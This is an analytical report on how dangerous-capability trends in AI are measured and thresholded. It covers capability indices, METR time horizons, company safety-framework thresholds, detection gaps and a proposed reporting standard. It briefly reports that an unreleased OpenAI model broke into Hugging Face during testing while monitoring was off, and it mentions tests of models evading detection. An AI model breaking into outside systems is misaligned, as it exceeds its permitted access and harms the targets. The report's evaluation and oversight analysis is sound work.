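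The update includes tasks that test judgement as well as coding. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that METR's staff considered none of the resulting evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

A task that every model fails is hard to place on any index. Suppose a model fails all of 20 independent attempts. Its true success rate is probably below 14%, so the task is at least 1.8 units harder than one the model would pass half the time. The gap could be 2 units or 20. The failures are evidence that the model is weak at this task, but they can't be used to estimate how long that weakness will last.

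### Whether the unit means anything

The formula doesn't set the zero point or the size of a unit. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* set them by giving WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1. The ECI instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score at 130 and GPT-5's at 150 (Epoch AI, *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*). These choices don't distort trends, because steady growth remains steady after shifting the scale or resizing its units.

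Stretching the scale unevenly, however, can change the shape of a trend. Suppose a model's ability θ is 0, 1, 2 and 3 in successive years. Measured instead as A = exp(θ), it is 1, 2.7, 7.4 and 20. If we also convert each test's difficulty b to B = exp(b), then with a discrimination of 1 the chance of passing is A/(A + B), the same as before. Test results therefore can't show which scale is right, even though growth is steady on the first and accelerates on the second.

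This is a serious problem for claims about how much faster progress has become. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's central estimate as roughly twice the rate of progress between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3 times. Part of the evidence is that progress on the ECI was about twice as fast. "Twice as fast" is only meaningful if a point near the top of the index represents as much progress as a point lower down. Outsiders can't easily check the estimate against other evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative.

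Two points reduce this problem but don't remove it entirely. On the log-odds scale, an extra unit of ability always multiplies the odds of passing a given task by the same factor, so the unit has a definite meaning in terms of success rates. Uneven stretching also can't explain every difference in speed. If reasoning models move through the same range of scores faster than non-reasoning models, they are faster on any scale that keeps the scores in the same order.

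Forecasts of particular results are safer than claims about the speed of progress because people can check them, but it may take years of results to show which of several rival trends is right. For example, the growth curves in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fit past results about equally well but give very different forecasts.

### One number for many skills

Giving each model a single ability score assumes that models which are better at one thing are better at everything. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges that this is false but assumes it for simplicity. Its prediction errors show where the assumption fails. Several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on a coding benchmark. Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern.

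Hazardous skills can also improve at different rates. Irregular's tests of two successive OpenAI models, described earlier, showed a large gain in finding and exploiting software flaws but almost none in evading detection.

Models may improve at different rates even on related skills, such as finding a flaw and writing the code to exploit it. Suppose models start with a 50% chance of success at each, and their log-odds rise by 2 a year for finding flaws and by 0.5 for exploiting them. Measured ability would rise by about 1.25 a year on a suite with equal numbers of both tasks, but by about 1.6 on a suite with three times as many flaw-finding tasks. If an attack needs both skills, and they succeed independently, applying the 1.25 rate to each would predict that 85% of attacks succeed after two years. The true figure would be 72%, because the weaker skill limits how often the whole attack succeeds.

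A general index can also hide a danger that a biosecurity official would want to know about. Suppose a model does no better than its predecessor on 40 benchmarks, but its score on a forty-first, which measures how well it can help with pathogens, rises from 12% to 88%. If every benchmark counts equally, the model's estimated ability rises by only about 0.1, as if its score had gone from 50% to 52% on every benchmark.

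Evaluators can reduce this problem by estimating several abilities for each model, or by building a separate index for each field. Epoch AI has made one for mathematics. Narrower indices have fewer tasks, so their estimates are less certain and they reach their ceilings sooner. A general index is still useful alongside them because it predicts how a model should do on each test. A biology score far above the prediction is a reason to investigate, even if the general index has hardly moved.

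Success on benchmarks may also differ from success at real work, even when an index combines many benchmarks. For the earlier comparison with OpenAI's and Google's internal research, Naam converted ECI scores into METR horizons. The levels didn't match, and OpenAI's internal 80% horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

### Drawing a line on the scale

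A score of 160 is little help to an official deciding whether a model needs safeguards unless they know what a model with that score can do. Epoch AI works this out for benchmarks by converting each ECI value back into the benchmark scores expected of a model at that level. An evaluator could do the same for a dangerous task and set the score line at the ability where a model's predicted chance of success reaches, say, 50%.

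The evaluator has then chosen a reliability level again, which no longer affects the growth rate but can move the date considerably. If frontier ability keeps rising by 0.55 units a year, the predicted success rate on a task with a discrimination of 1 takes two and a half years to go from 50% to 80%. On a task with a discrimination of 4, it takes less than eight months. Setting the line at 80% instead of 50% delays the safeguards by that much, and the index can't be used to decide whether that delay is too long. A framework could respond to a break in the index's trend instead of a fixed score, but someone would still have to decide how large a break should count.

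## Capability thresholds in company safety frameworks

Nine of the 12 company safety frameworks that METR catalogued in 2025 had capability thresholds, according to Anterola and colleagues. Companies write these thresholds in words, such as "significantly help", so their staff have to choose which test score counts as reaching them.

### What the frameworks cover

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI treat dangerous cyber abilities quite differently:

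| Framework | Cyber threshold |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | None |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (September 2025) | Enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" |
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025), High level | Removes bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, by automating either complete attacks on reasonably hardened targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws |
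| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025), Critical level | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems unaided, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal |

OpenAI's thresholds depend on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's threshold depends on how much harm the model would add compared with a world without generative AI. Anterola and colleagues point out that a model could therefore reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold.

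Harm depends on who can use a model, so the same model can fall below or above a harm threshold with the same test scores. Suppose a company sets its threshold at $1 billion of added expected harm a year, and a model would add $800 million if the public could use it through an online service. If the company published the model's weights instead, and the harm doubled because criminals could remove the safeguards, the model would exceed the threshold at $1.6 billion.

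Estimates of harm are also very uncertain. Anterola and colleagues start from cybercrime damage of about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. If a model raised that damage by 0.5%, the extra harm could be between $500 million and $5 billion. A $1 billion threshold falls within that range, so even a perfect measurement of the model's ability couldn't show whether the model had crossed it.

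For biology, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has two thresholds. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with a background such as an undergraduate science degree to make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. It reaches the higher one if a well-funded team could use it to develop a new weapon without recruiting one of the few hundred specialists who could do the work in a world with only the best AI models of 2023. This fixed baseline keeps uplift from looking flat, as it can when each model is compared with its predecessor. Such wording is still hard to turn into numbers. Anterola and colleagues tried their expected-harm method on biology and concluded that there was too little evidence to support a numerical threshold.

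Anthropic's threshold for AI research is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has become twice as fast for reasons that probably include automation. Anterola and colleagues also propose a threshold based on the rate of progress, and find that it covers all three companies' wording for AI research.

These thresholds have changed considerably. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic originally promised to pause if a model was about to reach a new level before adequate safeguards were ready. A February 2026 revision separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic said it couldn't commit to following alone. The revision also dropped cyber attacks, for which Anthropic had never settled on a threshold. Anthropic revised the framework four more times by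 July, and the table of contents of its *Risk Report* (2026) lists updates to the thresholds for AI research and for new weapons.

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework, most of which dated from 2023, because it no longer fitted the company's systems (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). In late September, the company was still working on a framework for its new practices, according to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. Plotting the dates on which models "crossed a threshold" across these revisions combines several different thresholds in one trend.

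### From a sentence to a score line

The wording of OpenAI's High level for cyber leaves several choices open. "End-to-end" suggests that a model must complete the whole attack to pass. But "automating" an attack could mean succeeding once in ten attempts or nine times in ten. If the log-odds of success rise by two a year, as in the earlier invented example, a model crosses the threshold 2.2 years later under the second reading than under the first. The evaluator also has to decide whether a "reasonably hardened" target has people watching for intruders.

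The Critical definition joins its two halves with "or", so the crossing date is when a model first meets either half. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level because, with the right tools and access, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. That ability matches the first half. Irregular had found that the model's abilities did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. If Irregular meant complete attacks, its finding mostly concerns the second half, and both conclusions can be right. If the definition required both halves, Irregular's finding would have been a reason to keep Astra below the Critical level.

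The kind of score line evaluators use on a test affects what progress looks like. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company keep its existing safeguards if a model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. A score below a rule-out line can support that judgement, since evaluators take it as evidence that the model lacks the ability. Progress below the line then has no effect on the verdict. A very small difference in score can also change the verdict if it crosses the line. The margin by which GPT-5.5 Pro passed OpenAI's test of practical laboratory know-how, mentioned earlier, would be one question on a test of 60.

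OpenAI's 30-point biochemistry alert can miss a series of 20-point gains because the baseline resets with every release. If OpenAI instead compared every release with GPT-5.5, the second 20-point gain would set off the alert.

Other score lines stop being useful because models reach the top of the test. *OpenAI prepares Astra with restricted access to advanced cyber capabilities* reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing code to exploit software flaws. Its successors can't score higher, so evaluators would need a harder test to see further progress, and they would have to move the score line too. If the old line was 80% and the new test is three units harder in log-odds, a model at the old line would score only 17% on the new test. Keeping the line at 80% would delay the crossing by 18 months if ability rises by two log-odds units a year, and a chart of the scores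 would appear to show a sudden fall in ability.

OpenAI used public and private benchmarks together with expert assessments for Astra, rather than relying on one score. Anthropic states in its policy that it can't yet specify in great detail in advance which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. This flexibility is reasonable when tests stop being informative within a year, but it means outsiders can't tell from published scores when a model crossed a threshold.

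### How much warning a line gives

A low capability threshold gives a company more time to respond than a high one, but it raises more false alarms, so crossing it is weaker evidence of danger. Suppose a company tests 20 models over several years and four of them have a dangerous ability. A low threshold flags all four and eight harmless models, so only a third of its alarms are correct. A high threshold flags two of the dangerous models and one harmless one, so two thirds of its alarms are correct, but it misses the other two dangerous models.

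Both kinds of mistake can do harm. During testing, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin reports that OpenAI wasn't running its monitoring on that model because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated the model's capabilities. The monitoring that OpenAI then made mandatory for its most capable training runs takes about 20% extra computing. Safeguards also burden users. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged its limits on Astra would block some legitimate defensive work. Blocking that work may well be justified if a model is dangerous, but it would have no benefit if the model were harmless.

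A company can reduce the conflict by using both lines, with the easy one triggering closer testing and preparation and the hard one triggering the full safeguards. The time between them is the number of doublings from one line to the other, multiplied by the doubling time. This table gives the lead time before a danger level of eight hours, at AISI's two cyber rates and the 3.6 months that Kinniment and colleagues estimated on METR's suites:

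| Alert level | Doublings to 8 hours | At 8 months each | At 4.7 months | At 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 4 | 32 months | 19 months | 14 months |
| 1 hour | 3 | 24 months | 14 months | 11 months |
| 2 hours | 2 | 16 months | 9 months | 7 months |
| 4 hours | 1 | 8 months | 5 months | 4 months |

An alert level that gives two years' warning with a doubling time of eight months gives less than one year's warning with a doubling time of 3.6 months. It would be better to set the alert level according to how long the safeguards take to build. If they take 12 months and the danger level is eight hours, the alert should go off at about 170 minutes with a doubling time of eight months, at 82 minutes with 4.7 months, and at 48 minutes with 3.6 months. The alert level therefore needs to come down whenever the trend speeds up, even if the danger level stays the same.

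Errors in the horizons matter less if the alert and danger levels both come from the same task suite. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error in human times could shift METR's horizons by a factor of 2.3. If every horizon is too long by that factor, models appear to reach both the one-hour alert level and the eight-hour danger level too early, but the levels are still three doublings apart. The error matters more if the danger level comes from elsewhere, such as a real attack that takes a professional eight hours. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or between five and six months at 4.7 months per doubling, which is a large part of a 14-month lead time.

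The calculation also assumes that models are released often enough for one to land between the two thresholds, but a single release can cross both. An alert can't give much notice if the model that triggers it turns out to be the dangerous one. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the Critical threshold. Two weeks later the company concluded that Astra did meet it, and two days after that it released the model with stronger protections, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

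Short notice is a particular problem at the Critical level. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a High model needs safeguards before the company deploys it, but a Critical model needs them during development. By the time a test shows that a finished model is Critical, part of the period in which it needed safeguards has already passed. A warning from an earlier, weaker model would be more useful. OpenAI did something similar for biology in June 2025, when it set out stronger safeguards as its models approached the High level.

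### Gaps between tests

Lead time depends on having tests near both lines. Bova and colleagues model what happens when evaluators have no tests for part of the range. They place every danger on a single scale, on which an AI system has a true level y_t. The evaluators report the highest level that their tests detect. The test sensitivity r(u) describes how readily the tests detect an ability at level u. The chance that the reported level is no higher than y is then

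F(y) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y to y_t

The chance of detecting that a system has passed a danger threshold y* is 1 − F(y*). If the sensitivity is 1 throughout, that chance is 63% for a system one level past the threshold and 86% for a system two levels past it.

In this invented example, the true capability level rises by one each year, and the danger threshold is at level 7. The sensitivity is 1 except between levels 6 and 8, where there are no tests.

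| True level | Average reported level | Chance of detecting that level 7 has been passed | The same chance with no gap in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.0 | 0% | 0% |
| 6 | 5.0 | 0% | 0% |
| 7 | 5.0 | 0% | 0% |
| 8 | 5.0 | 0% | 63% |
| 9 | 7.3 | 63% | 86% |
| 10 | 8.7 | 86% | 95% |

With the gap, the average reported level stalls for two years and then rises by 2.3 levels in the next, although the true level rises steadily. Without it, the average reported level would stay about one level below the true level, so the trend would still be right. The gap would probably also delay by a year the point at which evaluators learn that the system has passed the threshold.

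Bova and colleagues recommend dividing effort between tests close to the current frontier and tests of more severe dangers. Tests near the frontier keep the trend accurate, while tests of more severe dangers limit how long a crossing can go unnoticed. Their model can't be used to decide how easy an alert threshold should be to cross, because it assumes that systems always fail tests above their true level and so includes missed dangers but no false alarms. It also puts every danger on one scale, which is a strong assumption because an AI system can improve at exploiting flaws without improving at evading detection.

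### One completed attack as a common line

Companies choose their own tests and thresholds, so outsiders can't easily compare them. Anterola and colleagues propose minimum thresholds for the whole industry, which companies could make stricter. For cyber attacks, a model would meet their proposed minimum if it completed full attacks at any rate evaluators can distinguish from zero. They prefer this yes-or-no threshold to a numerical one.

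There are good reasons for that preference. A threshold at a 10% success rate is hard to defend over one at 5% or 20%, and companies would have an incentive to argue for the highest number. A model that completes a long attack even once has also shown that it can do every step, which is alarming if attackers can keep trying.

Anterola and colleagues judge whether a success rate differs from zero by its Clopper–Pearson lower bound, a standard estimate of the lowest rate still compatible with the results. For one success in ten attempts, the bound at one-sided 95% confidence is about 0.5%, the rate at which a model would get at least one success only 5% of the time. For one success in 100 attempts, it is about 0.05%. The bound is zero only when every attempt fails, so it adds nothing to simply checking whether the model has ever succeeded.

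As with any rule based on a first completion, the outcome then depends on the number of attempts. If they are independent, the chance of triggering the floor is:

| True success rate | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 2% | 18% | 87% | Almost 100% |
| 10% | 65% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

If two companies had equally capable models with a true success rate of 2%, the one that tested more thoroughly would be nearly five times as likely to have to add safeguards. If evaluators ran more attempts each year as testing got cheaper, they would also see models cross the threshold earlier, even if ability grew no faster.

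A numerical line, such as requiring the lower bound to exceed 10%, avoids this problem. A model with a true rate of 2% would almost never cross it, however many attempts it made. Small samples would still be a problem, though. The first version of Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts on The Last Ones. Its lower bound is about 9%, so it would have stayed below the line. The later version succeeded in 6 of 10, and its lower bound of about 30% would have crossed it.

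The simplest way to fix the yes-or-no rule is to set the number of attempts, the token budget and the network in advance. A better way may be to require companies to show that the upper confidence bound on the success rate is low. Ten failures in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate as high as 26%, so they are weak evidence that a model lacks the capability. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%, a company would need 59 attempts without a success, or 93 with one. Companies that tested less would then find it harder to avoid safeguards. This brings back a number that somebody has to defend, but the yes-or-no rule already has one in the number of attempts.

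### Thresholds on the trend itself

Anthropic's threshold for AI research is partly a rate of growth, so every measurement choice behind the trend can determine whether the company has crossed it. The rate must be double both what Anthropic would expect and the fastest it has seen over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for much of the increase.

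METR's investigation at Anthropic, which estimated roughly a doubling, shows how much the answer can vary. The main measurement was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives most of the figures in this table, and Mowshowitz gives the second:

| Choice of data or method | Recent pace relative to the earlier pace |
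|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, including its newest unreleased ones | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| An earlier estimate, without those newest models | About 1.7 times |
| All developers' models | 1.4 times |
| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |

Estimates of the speedup fall on both sides of a factor of two. Mowshowitz notes that analysts who use only public models can even argue for a single jump at Claude Mythos with no lasting change of pace. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, still considers METR's central finding significant, and METR had other evidence that Anthropic redacted. Progress has very probably sped up, but these figures can't show that the factor is two rather than 1.7.

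People have therefore disagreed about whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just under two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had crossed their early warning threshold.

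By November, Anthropic was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concluded from METR's findings that the company already had. That reading is reasonable if "about twice" is enough. But a threshold of exactly two reduces an estimate that could easily be 1.5 or 2.8 to a yes or a no, so Anthropic would do better to publish the estimate and its interval alongside its conclusion.

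The measured acceleration depends on the baseline as much as on the recent pace. Suppose a general index is now rising by 24 points a year. That is four times the 6 points a year that Epoch AI found for non-reasoning models, but only 1.7 times the 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived. Anthropic requires the baseline to be the fastest extended period, which rules out the slower rate. But the baseline is also supposed to exclude significant help from AI, and AI may already have been useful in 2025. If AI had raised the pace by 20% during METR's baseline period, the measured ratio of 1.9 would become about 2.3 relative to unaided progress.

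Judging whether progress has doubled also requires an assumption about how the old trend would have continued. Anthropic defines double progress as two years' worth of baseline progress in one year. In its example, computing power and better algorithms together multiply a model's effective scale by 9 in a normal year, so double progress multiplies it by 81, assuming exponential growth. If an analyst instead extended the first year's gain in a straight line, from 1 to 9 to 17, a 17-fold increase would be enough. Epoch AI fitted seven kinds of trend when it tested for acceleration, and several of them already include acceleration. If the baseline was already accelerating, even a doubled pace might not count as a break from the trend.

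A change in pace also takes time to detect with a threshold on the trend. Suppose the baseline is 14 points a year, the pace suddenly doubles, and each model's score has a standard error of 2 points. The extra gain would take nearly five months to reach about 5.7 points, the level at which it is clearly larger than the error in comparing two models. Anthropic's wording partly allows for this delay, because it also counts a doubling that the company expects but has not yet observed.

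A threshold on researchers' productivity would probably give an earlier warning. Cotra estimates that to double overall progress, AI must make software progress two to three times as fast, because growth in computing power also contributes. If researchers' work and experimental computing matter equally to software progress, the work must speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Researchers could therefore be working twice as fast well before the overall trend doubles.

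Productivity is hard to measure, though. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the company's survey of how staff used its models provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the survey's small sample and the framing of its questions.

Test ceilings are a worse problem for a trend threshold than for a fixed score threshold. A model that answers every question correctly has crossed any score threshold on that test, but an index built from saturated tests grows more slowly as models improve. Bot Mutiny, citing METR's assessment, notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, so the measured acceleration could fade even as actual acceleration continued. Anthropic's other condition, that models could replace its researchers, doesn't depend on a trend. METR found that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions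 to the most important parts of model training, so that condition is unmet even if the pace of progress has doubled.

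## Reporting how much a trend depends on its threshold

METR's estimates of how much Anthropic's progress had sped up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how it analysed the scores. METR reported the other estimates along with its main one, so readers can see how unsettled the answer is. The EU's code of practice for advanced AI and the laws of California and New York don't explicitly require companies to do the same for their own thresholds.

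### What the rules require

The EU's requirements go furthest. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how companies can meet their safety duties under the EU's AI Act. Companies choose whether to sign it, but CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains that regulators will assume that those following it comply with the Act.

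Two state laws, *California SB 53* (State of California, 2025) and New York's RAISE Act, place their main duties on companies with revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. The RAISE Act got its current text from *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026) and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026).

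| | EU Code | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Measurable tiers based on capabilities, at least one of them not yet reached | Company describes how it defines and assesses its own |
| Forecasts | Estimate of when a model will pass the highest tier reached so far | No requirement |
| Uncertainty | Assumptions behind the forecast, and a safety margin | No specific requirement |
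| Test results | All relevant results and how the company scored them, sent to the EU's AI Office | Published summary |
| Outside testing | Required, with exceptions | Company summarises how far outsiders were involved |
| Results under other thresholds | No explicit requirement | No explicit requirement |

The forecast is the part of the Code most relevant to trend estimates. A company must justify its forecast, which it can give as a range of dates or as a probability distribution. But it could base the whole forecast on 50% reliability without calculating the date at 80%.

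Some of the Code's other provisions come close to requiring a sensitivity analysis. Companies must report how scores compare "across the evaluation settings", so a company that tried three token budgets would have to report all three if they mattered to the risk. It is less clear whether a company that tried only one would have to try another, although the glossary's examples of how to show that a result is sound include rerunning tests under different conditions and varying individual parts of them.

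Under the Code, a company could also choose a threshold after seeing results. It must finalise its framework at least two weeks before it puts a model on the market, but it may have finished most of its tests by then. It can revise the framework later if it records how and why.

California's legislature declared that the government and the public need "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but the law lets each company define its own thresholds and publish only summaries. A company could arguably comply by writing that its model stayed below its cyber threshold, without giving a reliability level. Both states ban materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Those bans might apply to a company that ran ten analyses and published only the most reassuring one, but statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt.

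Neither California nor New York requires an outside audit. Earlier Californian proposals would have required one, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that New York dropped its audit requirement from the final version. But New York has given a new office the power to make rules, which may be the easiest route to a more detailed standard.

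American federal guidance is voluntary. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sought comments until March 2026 on a draft about running automated tests (NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*), and in November it did the same for uplift studies (NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026)). The earlier draft is one basis for *Best Practice* (2026) by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes that includes AISI. *Best Practice* advises evaluators to define what they are measuring in advance, avoid tests that are too easy or too hard, and record how each change to a test affected the results. It doesn't cover how to interpret results, and it leaves to other documents most of the special problems of testing AI agents, which is how the cyber and time-horizon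 trends are measured.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the White House finalised a voluntary framework in August 2026 for testing models' hacking abilities. Wang (2026) reports in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that it had not released the document or the metrics when it announced the framework. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell what would count as a pass.

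### Confidence intervals and sensitivity analyses

Companies often report uncertainty as a confidence interval, which estimates how much a result might change if evaluators repeated the same procedure on a fresh sample. It doesn't show how much the result depends on the threshold. Evaluators can measure that with a sensitivity analysis, in which they alter part of the procedure, such as the threshold, and see how much the result changes.

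*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a sample from a much larger population of possible questions. Suppose a model passes 60 of 100 tasks with a budget of 2.5 million tokens. The 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 50% to 70%. With 50 million tokens it passes 72 tasks, and the interval runs from about 63% to 81%. Each interval describes how the model might do on other tasks with the same budget. If the suite had 10,000 tasks and the success rates were the same, the first interval would shrink to between 59% and 61%, but the larger budget would still add 12 points, so the choice of budget would matter just as much.

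Even the sampling error depends on whether the evaluator wants the model's success rate on this suite or on similar tasks in general. If the model always passes the same 60 tasks and always fails the other 40, its success rate on the suite is exactly 60%, with no uncertainty, but its rate on similar tasks could still be 50% or 70%. A NIST report by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) proposes statistical models for handling this difference. According to a summary by Future Ethics, the report finds that evaluators confuse the two rates and often calculate intervals with methods that don't match the figure they publish.

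METR calculates its intervals by resampling. It draws task families at random from the suite, allowing repeats, then draws tasks within each family and attempts within each task. It fits the success curve to the resampled data and repeats the process many times. The spread of the resulting horizons gives the interval. This accounts for chance in which tasks the suite includes, which METR considers the largest source of uncertainty, but not for errors in the human times or the choice of curve.

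METR found that reasonable changes of method generally kept a model's horizon inside its interval. This is only partly reassuring because the intervals are very wide, and it is even less reassuring for a trend. If a choice of method shortens weak models' horizons by 15% and lengthens strong models' by 15%, every horizon may stay inside its interval while growth from the weak models to the strong ones looks 35% larger. The penalty in METR's old software had this kind of effect.

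The intervals can also make a difference between models look more uncertain than it is. METR calculates each model's interval separately, although the models attempt the same tasks. An unusually easy set of tasks would raise two models' horizons together and leave the ratio between them much the same. Evaluators who want an interval for growth should therefore use the same resampled tasks for every model.

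As an example of a sensitivity analysis of a crossing date, the table shows estimates of when frontier models reach a horizon of eight hours, counting from the release of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The alternative horizons use the largest changes METR found among reasonable curves, and the doubling times are METR's recent and original estimates.

| Horizon used for Opus 4.6 | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
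|---|---|---|
| 50% reliability, main curve: 12 hours | Already reached | Already reached |
| 50% reliability, lowest alternative: 7.8 hours | February 2026 | February 2026 |
| 80% reliability, main curve: 70 minutes | December 2026 | September 2027 |
| 80% reliability, highest alternative: 2 hours 20 minutes | August 2026 | February 2027 |

Changing the curve moves the date by days at 50% reliability and by four to seven months at 80%, while changing the reliability level moves it by six to 19 months. A company could defensibly publish only the date in the top row or only the one in the third, but an official reading it would not know that the other existed.

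### A reporting standard

A useful report of a dangerous-capability trend would contain eight things.

1. The pass criterion, the number of attempts per task and the token budget. Company reports differ on these. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists flexible token limits in cyber tests and, in tests of weapons-related knowledge, results that count a task as passed if any of five tries succeeds. A model that succeeds on 13% of independent tries would score 50% under that rule.

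2. The success rate on each task. With these, readers can apply their own reliability level, fit their own curve and check whether a few tasks drive the result. An average for the whole suite allows none of this.

3. The doubling time and the crossing date at several reliability levels, such as 20%, 50% and 80%. The report should also state whether each model had its own slope, because a shared slope forces the doubling times to agree.

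4. Graded results beside pass/fail results, wherever a task has stages. They can give warning before any model finishes, but the report should say how the evaluator weighted the stages.

5. The share of tasks that each model always passes and the share it always fails. A large share at either end warns readers that the horizon depends heavily on the assumed curve.

6. The doubling time with each model left out in turn, and under other curve shapes. AISI has done the first for its cyber trend and METR has done the second for its horizons. If leaving out one model changes the doubling time from four months to seven, the estimate is really about that model.

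7. The date on which the evaluator fixed the thresholds, and any later changes. Otherwise readers can't tell whether the evaluator chose the score line before or after seeing which side of it the model fell on.

8. When the task suite changes, results for the same models on the old and new suites. Readers can then tell a change of suite from a change of pace, provided that at least two of the models differ clearly in ability and none is near the ceiling or floor of either suite.

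METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is one of the best documented, so it is a fair test of the standard. "No figure" marks what METR's note on modelling assumptions does not report.

| Item | What METR has published |
|---|---|
| Pass criterion | Pass or fail, with graded tasks converted at the level of human performance |
| Attempts per task | Usually eight |
| Token budget | No figure |
| Success rate per task | Rates for several named public tasks; outside researchers have also analysed results for 228 tasks |
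| Horizon at 50% reliability | 11 hours 59 minutes (95% interval 5.3 to 66 hours) |
| Horizon at 80% reliability | 70 minutes |
| Doubling times | 212 days at 50% and 213 days at 80%, from a study that predates this model |
| Graded results | No figure |
| Tasks at the ceiling | Nearly all within the model's reach, but no exact share |
| Other curve shapes | 50% horizon up to 35% shorter, 80% horizon up to twice as long |
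| Private tasks only | 50% horizon of 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Task lengths capped at eight hours | 50% horizons of recent models 10% to 15% shorter |
| Choices fixed in advance | METR tried the alternatives after publishing its main estimate |
| Old and new suites | 14 earlier models re-estimated on the new suite |

METR did more than any rule requires. The most important gap is the token budget, because larger budgets help recent models like Opus 4.6 the most, at least on cyber tasks.

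AISI's cyber trend would have entries in different rows, including the token budget and the doubling time with each model left out in turn. It would have no 50% doubling time to compare with the 80% one, and no crossing date, which AISI has said its evidence can't support.

### Too many numbers to choose from

A company that calculates many results can draw attention to the most reassuring one. Suppose a model is just above a danger line, and each of eight reasonable analyses has a 20% chance of putting it below the line. If the analyses were independent, there would be an 83% chance that at least one did so. The true chance is lower because the analyses would use data from the same attempts, but it could easily be high enough to matter.

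The usual remedy is preregistration, in which the company records one headline figure and a fixed set of alternatives before testing, then publishes all of them afterwards. It can still add analyses it thinks of later, but readers will know they were not in the plan. If the plan would reveal something hazardous, the company can give it to a regulator before testing starts.

The plan must also cover what to do if the results disagree. Zhao's preregistered plan for the arithmetic tasks did not. A company could commit to applying its full safeguards if the headline figure crosses the line, and to testing more closely if any of the alternative figures does. This would cause some false alarms, but they would lead only to extra testing.

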